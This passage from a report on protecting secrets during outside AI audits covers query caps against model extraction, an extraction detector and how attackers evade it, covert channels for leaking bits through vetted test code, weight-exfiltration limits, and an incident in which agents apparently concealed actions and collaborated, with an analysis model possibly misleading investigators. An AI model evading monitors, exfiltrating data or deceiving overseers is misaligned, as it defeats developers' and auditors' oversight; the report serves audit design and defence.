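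| Four logits | Last layer, up to the unknown matrix G | About 102 million | 3,400 times |
| A written solution | One narrow skill, as in the school mathematics experiment | 2,000 | 1/15 |

A cap of 30,000 queries stops attacks that collect four logits at a time, but not those that use full logits. A cap low enough to stop the latter would allow only about eight replies of 500 tokens. So a cap protects the hidden dimension and the last layer only if the developer also limits what each answer contains. Even then, it does not protect a narrow skill, because 30,000 written answers are far more than the small student model needed.

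The gap also closes as failures become rarer. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, an auditor needs about three million trials without a failure. That is fewer than the 4.2 million queries that reveal a hidden dimension of 4,096, but far more than the roughly one million that reveal a hidden dimension of 2,048. For an audit this demanding, the developer would have to block the attack another way, such as by removing logit bias.

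### A separate cap for each prompt

Carlini and colleagues propose a narrower cap that counts only queries with logit bias, separately for each prompt. The developer chooses a size t and allows t/5 such queries per prompt. If each query reveals five logits, an attacker can learn at most t logits for any prompt. With t = 1,000, the limit is 200 queries per prompt, so the rank of the collected logits cannot exceed 1,000. The attacker then learns only that a model with 4,096 dimensions has at least 1,000. Carlini and colleagues say the cap protects models of size t or smaller, but by their own argument about rank, it protects models of size t or larger.

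The paper acknowledges that the proposal has drawbacks. As with a limit on the number of listed tokens, basing t on the model's real size would reveal that size. The system also has to store every user's past queries. One person can divide the work among many accounts, and the developer can prevent this only by pooling all its customers' records, which would put their privacy at risk.

Most of this is easier with a known auditor. The developer has to count queries from only one organisation, and only during the audit, and an auditor with named accounts cannot open many more unnoticed. The limit could still reveal the model's size, but the developer could avoid this problem by telling the auditor the hidden dimension under a confidentiality agreement. Rewording remains a problem, as it does for noise fixed to each prompt, because adding a space is enough to make a prompt count as new. An attacker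 could combine results from many variants of a prompt to approximate a logit vector, though the differences between the variants might make the result too inaccurate to be useful.

### Several auditors with one model

Several auditors testing the same model can pool their answers, which creates the same problem as many accounts. If each answer includes four logits, finding a hidden dimension of 4,096 would take 140 auditors with 30,000 queries each, which is unlikely, but five auditors with a million queries each could do it.

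The developer receives all the queries, so it can set one query limit for the whole group. A cap per prompt is harder to enforce, because the developer would have to compare one auditor's prompts with another's. It could store hashes instead of the prompts, but these would match only identical prompts.

A shared query total also weakens each audit. If five auditors divide 30,000 queries equally, each has 6,000, and finding no failures rules out only failure rates above one in 2,000. They can rule out lower failure rates by combining their results, if they all drew their prompts from the same kind of use. A ban on sharing answers should therefore still let auditors share counts of trials and failures.

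### Comparing traffic with normal use

A developer can also look for signs of extraction in the queries. Carlini and colleagues mention several earlier methods but warn that attackers can often evade them. A single query reveals little, because people who copy models mostly ask ordinary questions. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) therefore compares 1,500 queries at a time with past traffic that the developer believes to be normal.

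A small language model first turns each query into a list of numbers, with similar lists for queries of similar meaning. The detector then calculates a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within normal traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

For normal traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If they are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.35, the result is 0.3. The developer can set the alarm threshold without any examples of attacks, by comparing batches of normal traffic with one another and taking the score that 95 percent of these comparisons stay below.

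The researchers tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. The attack queries came from four published methods for copying a model and included medical questions, prompts based on a reading test called SQuAD, and text derived from Wikipedia. The normal queries came from real chatbot conversations and public datasets.

| Attacker's share of the window | Windows flagged |
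|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

Detection falls quickly as the attacker's share of queries shrinks, because the expected MMD² is proportional to the square of that share. At a 5 percent share, it is 1/400 of what it would be if every query came from the attacker. Larger windows help by reducing chance variation. On five of the pairings, the detector caught 1.2 percent of windows with a 5 percent share when each window held 100 queries, and 74.4 percent when each held 1,500.

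False alarms matter as much as detection. An older method that the researchers adapted, based on a measure called Mahalanobis distance, caught 70.5 percent of windows with a 5 percent share but also flagged 14.2 percent of normal windows. On a service with 10 million queries a day, it would raise about 950 false alarms a day, compared with 20 for the new detector.

An attacker can make detection harder by choosing queries that resemble normal traffic. In one test, this lowered the detection rate from 84 to 70 percent when attack queries made up 5 percent of traffic, but it also lowered the copied model's accuracy from 76.4 to 67.4 percent. A more serious weakness is that the traffic assumed to be normal may contain attacks. When attack queries made up 5 percent of that traffic, the detector flagged 62.7 percent of windows that contained only normal queries.

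Liu and colleagues used stored datasets rather than a live service, and all four attacks they tested collect a model's answers to train a copy of it. They did not test the attack on the last layer. That attack repeats one prompt thousands of times with different logit biases, which should be obvious even in a simple log.

### Why an audit looks like an attack

Audits would probably trigger such a detector. An auditor may send thousands of questions on one subject, often from a public test set and in a fixed template. One of the four attacks, Model Leeching, does almost exactly this with SQuAD questions. The normal traffic in the experiment included no audits, so the 0.3 percent false-alarm rate does not apply to them.

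An alarm could end a test early if the developer responds by suspending the account. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research*, which draws on a review of seven companies' policies, notes that companies can restrict accounts and that many block certain requests, which makes it harder for researchers to find safety problems. A developer can exempt auditors it knows. For example, OpenAI reports that it disabled some safeguards and enforcement while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested its protections against biological misuse.

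For a known auditor, the developer could compare the queries with an agreed test plan instead of ordinary traffic. Suppose a dishonest employee hides extraction queries among an audit's 30,000 queries, making up 5 percent of the total. This yields 1,500 answers, not far below the 2,000 that were enough to transfer the mathematics skill. The audit fills 20 windows, so a detector with an independent 59 percent chance of flagging each one would almost certainly raise an alarm. But 59 percent is an average over very different pairings. If the extraction queries closely resemble the audit's questions, the detector could miss all 20 windows. Comparing queries with the plan would also make honest follow-up questions look suspicious.

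Monitoring the prompts also shows the developer which failures the auditor is looking for, and a sudden run of similar prompts suggests that the auditor has found one. The developer could then fix the model's answers to those prompts before the report appears, or train the next model on the same prompts, which would make later scores misleading.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise not to undermine outside evaluations by storing or analysing test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission, according to a November comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. A detector that reads prompts analyses them even if it stores nothing, so the developer should ask for permission first. The developer can enforce a cap just by counting queries, tokens and log-probabilities, which reveals much less about the test than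 reading the prompts would.

### Limits that developers already use

Several developers told the institute how they limit outside evaluators, and the table gives their answers from 2025. OpenAI's answers and the length of access at Z.ai (then called Zhipu) come from a July survey, also by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

| Developer | Limit on queries | Longest continuous access | Are tests logged? |
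|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Higher than for customers, but capped | Over 2 weeks | Logging can be switched off on request, where feasible |
| Google DeepMind | Higher than for customers, but capped | 3 to 5 weeks | No, though evaluators may agree to share prompts and answers |
| xAI | Higher than for customers, but capped | Over 5 weeks | No |
| Z.ai | None | Over 3 weeks | No |

These are the companies' own statements, and they give no figures for the caps. Google DeepMind said it adapts the quota to the evaluator's needs and the type of test. This is sensible, because 30,000 short questions and 500 long agent tasks use an interface very differently.

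A daily query limit can work as well as a total limit for allowing an audit while hindering extraction. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, examined the two models over 15 days. An audit of 30,000 queries in that time would need 2,000 a day, which fits within a limit of 5,000 a day. Under the same limit, collecting 4.2 million answers would take more than two years.

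Apollo Research's access to the reasoning traces of the same two models is the closest precedent for limiting sensitive material in this way. Gomez and colleagues present it as evidence that limits on time and rate can make such access safe, but they do not give the limits, and the system card's passage on Apollo does not mention the arrangement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) confirms that several organisations could read models' reasoning directly, under security controls, to look for scheming or deliberate underperformance. It does not describe the controls in detail. The precedent shows that a developer was willing to grant this access, but gives little evidence about which limits would be safe or how they would affect a test.

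Gomez and colleagues also propose supervised sessions, which they call clean rooms. The auditor works on a virtual desktop that connects only to approved model interfaces, with the clipboard, external drives and screen capture disabled, and the system logs all activity. For the most sensitive material, the auditor has to visit the developer's headquarters. Clean rooms protect large secrets, such as weights, much better than small ones. They would make it hard to carry away 5,000 logit vectors, but an auditor who can run calculations in the room could find the vectors' rank there and remember the number 4,096.

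### Charging more for each query

A developer could instead charge enough per query to make extraction expensive. At one cent per query, an audit of 30,000 queries costs $300, and finding the hidden dimension with four logits per query costs about $42,000. At a dollar per query, these amounts rise to $30,000 and $4.2 million. The ratio stays the same, so a price that deters a well-funded competitor may also be too high for a small nonprofit auditor. With full logits, extraction would be far cheaper than the audit at any price per query.

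Auditors also may not pay for their own queries. OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors compensation, which can include credits for using its models. If the developer covers the bill, a high price does not deter a dishonest employee of the auditor. A price that rises steeply after the first 30,000 queries would target extraction better, but several auditors could divide the work so that each stays below that threshold.

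### What a cap costs the audit

A low cap makes it more likely that auditors will miss rare failures. The table shows the chance of seeing a failure at least once if it occurs once in 10,000 uses, and the failure rate an auditor could rule out with 95 percent confidence after seeing no failures.

| Queries allowed | Chance of seeing the failure | Failure rate a clean result rules out |
|---|---|---|
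| 1,000 | 9.5% | Above 1 in 330 |
| 3,000 | 26% | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | Above 1 in 3,300 |
| 30,000 | 95% | Above 1 in 10,000 |

Even 30,000 queries are enough for only one such claim, so an auditor who wants to make it separately for each of ten languages needs 300,000. Log-probabilities can greatly reduce the number when the failure begins with a known word, so a developer that sets a low cap has more reason to provide them.

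Caps also discourage auditors from adapting their tests to the answers. The researchers who extracted books from commercial models sometimes submitted many altered versions of a request before one worked. An auditor with few queries left might record the first refusal and move on. The auditor could reserve some queries for this kind of search, but they could not count towards the 30,000 trials, because prompts chosen to cause a failure are poor evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

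A single failure can also make the query budget too small. If one of 30,000 trials fails, the auditor can no longer claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. That claim would require about 47,400 trials in total, with no further failures. The auditor then has to ask the developer for about 17,400 more queries, and the developer can infer from the request that the test has found something. The developer could refuse, or delay its answer until after the model's release.

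This adds to developers' existing control over outside tests. OpenAI's published contract terms require assessors to get its written approval before publishing their work. To make auditors less dependent on the developer, the two sides could agree before testing that each failure automatically adds a fixed number of queries, or let a third party decide on extensions. The developer would still have to keep the model available long enough for auditors to run the extra queries.

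## Releasing only computed results

Even with a cap on queries, the auditor keeps the model's answers. A stricter arrangement keeps them with the developer. The auditor's test runs on the computers that hold the model and reads whatever data it needs, which may include activations or weights. Only a statistic, a verdict or a vetted report leaves those computers.

Releasing only computed results limits the damage if someone breaks into the auditor's systems, because the auditor never receives the logits or transcripts. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels that restrict what each employee knows.

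### Counting the bits that leave

One yes-or-no answer sorts the models a developer might have into two groups. A second answer can split each group again, making four, and k answers make at most 2ᵏ groups, even if the auditor chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. So k yes-or-no answers reveal at most k bits, no matter what information the test used to compute them.

For other outputs, the limit is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible values. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, or about 10 bits.

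| What leaves | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|
| One verdict | 1 bit |
| One percentage with one decimal place | About 10 bits |
| 30,000 verdicts | 30,000 bits |
| A plain-text report of 150,000 characters | 1.2 million bits |
| 30,000 answers of 1,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | About 5 × 10⁸ bits |
| For comparison: a trillion weights of 8 bits each | 8 × 10¹² bits |

The 30,000 written answers can therefore hold at most about 1/16,000 as much information as the weights. They actually hold much less, because most tokens are predictable. But this limit only rules out a literal copy of the weights. In the school mathematics experiment, about a megabyte of answers was enough to pass on a skill.

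### Short secrets and dishonest tests

Many secrets are far shorter than a model's weights. If a competitor has narrowed a model's hidden dimension down to 64 candidates, six yes-or-no answers can identify the right one, because 2⁶ is 64. A ten-digit phone number takes 34 answers. At 8 bits per character, 30,000 answers could reveal a hidden prompt of 3,750 characters.

A test for dangerous behaviour has no need to report details such as the model's weights or hidden dimension, but a dishonest employee of the auditor could write one that does. For example, a program labelled as a refusal test could return "yes" whenever a chosen bit of a chosen weight is 1. The developer therefore has to vet the code as well as measure how much it outputs. The developer also has to control what the auditor can observe indirectly, because a program could reveal one bit without returning a result by crashing,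 or taking longer to finish, whenever the hidden dimension exceeds 8,192.

OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes software for this way of working. An outside researcher writes code using made-up data. The owner of the real data then reads the code, runs it on that data and decides whether to release the result. Researchers have used the software to study recommendation algorithms at LinkedIn and Dailymotion.

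Reading the code is not enough when the test is itself a trained model, such as a probe for detecting lies. A probe can have thousands of weights, and nobody can tell from looking at them whether it also responds to something else. The auditor could instead train the probe on the developer's computers, using code and examples that the developer has checked. This approach shows the developer what the auditor is testing for, as monitoring the auditor's prompts does.

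### Measuring leakage by the chance of a correct guess

Min-entropy leakage, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed as a measure in 2009, compares an observer's chance of guessing a secret in one try before and after seeing the output. If X is the secret and Y the output, the two chances are

V(X) = max_x P(x)

V(X|Y) = Σ_y P(y) × max_x P(x|y)

and the leakage in bits is

L = log₂(V(X|Y) / V(X))

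If a model's hidden dimension is equally likely to be any of 64 values, an observer initially has a 1/64 chance of guessing it. An answer that reveals whether it is among the smaller 32 or the larger 32 raises that chance to 1/32, so it leaks one bit. Asking about a single value leaks the same amount. The answer is "yes" with probability 1/64, and the observer then knows the dimension. Otherwise, 63 values remain. Averaged over both answers, the chance of a correct guess is again 1/32.

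In general, k yes-or-no answers can raise an observer's chance of guessing a secret by at most a factor of 2ᵏ. For example, ten answers can raise a one-in-a-million chance to at most about one in 1,000. The developer can use this bound to limit the number of answers, provided it has a realistic idea of what the observer already knows.

Min-entropy leakage is a stricter measure than the average uncertainty that remains. For example, a faulty program might print a random 64-bit key in one run out of eight and nothing in the other seven. On average, 56 of the 64 bits remain unknown, but an observer has a one-in-eight chance of learning the entire key, so the min-entropy leakage is 61 bits.

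Random errors reduce the leakage of a verdict only slightly. If two models are equally likely and the developer reverses the verdict 5 percent of the time, as in the example with ε = 2.94, the verdict still leaks 0.93 bits.

### Limits on outgoing data

Some developers already measure outgoing data to protect their weights from theft. In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights. The limits are meant to give the company time to notice a theft, since a thief would have to move a very large file.

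A trillion 8-bit weights fill one terabyte. If outbound traffic were limited to one megabyte per second, copying them would take 11.6 days, or about half that if the thief first compressed them to 4 bits per weight. A developer can't lower the limit much on computers that serve customers, because the answers sent to customers count as outbound traffic too.

Auditors need to send far less data out of their room. The 150,000-character report in the table takes up 0.15 megabytes, so the developer could allow one megabyte for a whole audit. Smuggling out the weights would then take a million audits. Images need separate treatment because they are large and someone can hide data in their pixels. Releasing charts as tables of rounded numbers avoids both problems.

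But one megabyte still has room for design details and useful answers, so someone also has to read what leaves.

### The precedent of nuclear inspections

Inspectors verifying a disarmament agreement may need to confirm that a closed container holds a nuclear warhead. A detailed radiation measurement could do this but might also reveal the warhead's design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a solution called an information barrier, and the United Kingdom and Norway later built one together.

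The device has a radiation detector and a small computer inside a sealed housing. The detector records the gamma rays from the container, and the computer uses them to calculate, for example, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. If the ratio is below an agreed limit, such as 0.1, a green light comes on; otherwise, a red one does. The inspectors see only the light, and the device keeps no record of the measurement. A device that also checks for plutonium and for a minimum mass reveals three bits.

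Neither side trusts a device the other has prepared. The owner of the warhead worries that the device secretly stores the measurement. The inspectors worry that it contains a switch that turns the light green on command. Each side wants to examine the device last, because whoever has it last could alter it.

The two sides can build several identical devices together. The inspectors then choose at random which one to use and which ones to take apart, and the owner keeps the one that was used. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser presented a device built around a processor from the 1970s. The processor's manufacturer is very unlikely to have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later, and the chip is simple enough to examine.

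Another approach needs no trusted computer. Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in 2014 that the owner load each detector in advance with a secret count that a genuine warhead would bring to a set total. If a genuine warhead adds 300 at some position, the owner loads 700, and the inspectors read about 1,000. A fake that adds only 100 gives about 800. The inspectors choose at random which detectors to use on the suspect item and which to use on one they know is genuine, so the owner can't adjust the secret counts to suit a fake.

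AI auditors face the same conflict over the computer that runs their test, and that computer is far too complicated to take apart. They can try the test on models with known flaws, as inspectors can try a detector on known material, but they would still need evidence that the model they are testing is the one the developer uses. Inspectors also know in advance what they are looking for, while AI auditors may not. A result limited to a red or green light would have been little use to the people who investigated the Hugging Face breach, because they first had to find out what had happened.

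### How results left OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe that investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI covered the models involved; their instructions, actions and reasoning; any concealment or collaboration; and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

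OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited them back and added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

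The investigators could test how complete the second selection was because they also had a copy of the message board. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that they had slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. They could not have made this check with only a verdict or a summary from OpenAI.

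OpenAI then limited what the investigators could publish. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name and some figures, including details of the transcripts' length. The public version opens with a statement that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI took out nothing important to the conclusions.

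The developer's influence went beyond its formal rights. The investigators acknowledge that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions.

The investigation also relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had the model read them and pick out passages to check by hand. Some of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that the investigators overlooked for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. An audit that releases only computed results has the same weakness if the developer supplies the program that computes them.

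### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and, as Reuters reported, to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised evaluators "employee-like access". Such promises are voluntary, as were the companies' earlier agreements with the government. In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with both companies for access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

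Anthropic published its terms in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. In November, OpenAI published separate terms for each of its four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the pilots, and thezvi reports some of the publication rules.

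| Arrangement | Access | Rules for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Six people with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Similar to the second tier |
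| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions; special rule for what employees say |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's access to Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged documents and the models' architecture. The architecture may be hard to withhold. If METR's tools return full logits or complete activations, METR can calculate the hidden dimension from them, and only its agreement with Anthropic would prevent it from doing so.

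Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the report's conclusions. The confirmation requirement helps keep rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of a true statement that Apollo can't prove independently.

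Critics said OpenAI's terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A redaction leaves a visible gap in the report, but an assessor may never find out about a conversation that didn't take place, so in that respect these restrictions matter more.

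### When the evidence is the secret

Some claims are hard to check without handing over the material the developer wants to protect. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a way to check one such claim. A client who pays a company to fine-tune a model wants to know whether the company did the training as agreed, since it could have skipped steps or invented the training records.

During training, the company saves the complete state at regular intervals and publishes a hash of the record of each step. If the company later changed a record, it would no longer match its published hash. The auditor chooses steps at random only after training ends. For each one, the auditor loads the last state saved before it, repeats the training from there and compares the result with the record.

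If k of N steps are false and the auditor checks s steps chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 200 steps and 10 checks, the chance is 5 percent for one false step and about 41 percent for ten. Looking first at steps with unusual records can make the audit cheaper. To reach a 90 percent chance of selecting a false step, it cut the median time by 49 and 67 percent in two tests where the company had changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. But skipped updates looked so ordinary that the same strategy took 38 percent longer than random checks.

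Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The auditor reports only "accept" or "reject", but needs the model, its saved states and the batches of training data to decide. This access is acceptable when the auditor works for a client who supplied the data. If an outside auditor used this method to check a leading developer's training, the evidence would include nearly everything the developer wants to keep secret.

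The auditor could do the replay on the developer's premises and take away only the verdict, but the developer's hardware would then need to be checked. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to prove that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. Xia and colleagues leave a private version of their own audit to future work, but they cite two systems that produce such proofs for fine-tuning. Generating the proofs takes a lot of computation.

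### What readers of a redacted report can check

Readers can check a redacted report's scope and methods, and whether its published figures agree with one another and with other accounts. They usually can't check the evidence behind the conclusions, so it helps to know what the auditor saw. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR had the unredacted text and judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers another Anthropic report and drew on a version with five passages missing from the public one. METR tried to mark each conclusion that rests on nonpublic evidence, so readers can decide how much weight to give it.

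A reviewer can read the full report without seeing the evidence behind it. METR (2025) had both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's first such report, but Gomez and colleagues note that METR's review relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions rather than on direct inspection of the sensitive material.

An auditor could also publish a hash of the unredacted report, so that a court or regulator that later obtained the full text could confirm that nobody had changed it. But if the redactions were short, such as phone numbers, readers could guess the missing text and check each guess against the hash, unless the auditor had added a long, secret random string to the report before hashing it. The size of a gap can also reveal information, since a black bar four digits wide rules out every five-digit number. Replacing each deletion with the same short mark hides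 its length.

### Who should decide on redactions

The developer knows best which details would help a competitor, but it also benefits from hiding embarrassing findings. Letting the auditor decide what to redact removes that conflict of interest, but an outsider may not recognise that an ordinary-looking number is valuable and may release it by accident. Some auditors also have business ties to the developer, which may make them reluctant to dispute a redaction. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with the company.

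Anthropic's terms for METR are a reasonable compromise. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, and METR can describe a removal and publicly dispute whether it was justified, without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors in large banks. But those inspectors work for a public authority with legal powers, whereas Anthropic itself chose METR. If the two disagree about a removal, readers cannot tell which side is right.

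A third party who could read the full report would be better placed to settle such disputes. This could be a regulator or an arbitrator whom both sides accept before the audit begins. The developer would have to show that each disputed passage falls into an agreed category, such as architecture or customer data, and that less specific wording would not be enough. A deadline would keep the developer from using the procedure to delay publication until after a model's release. In the meantime, the auditor could publish the rest of the report with the disputed passages marked.
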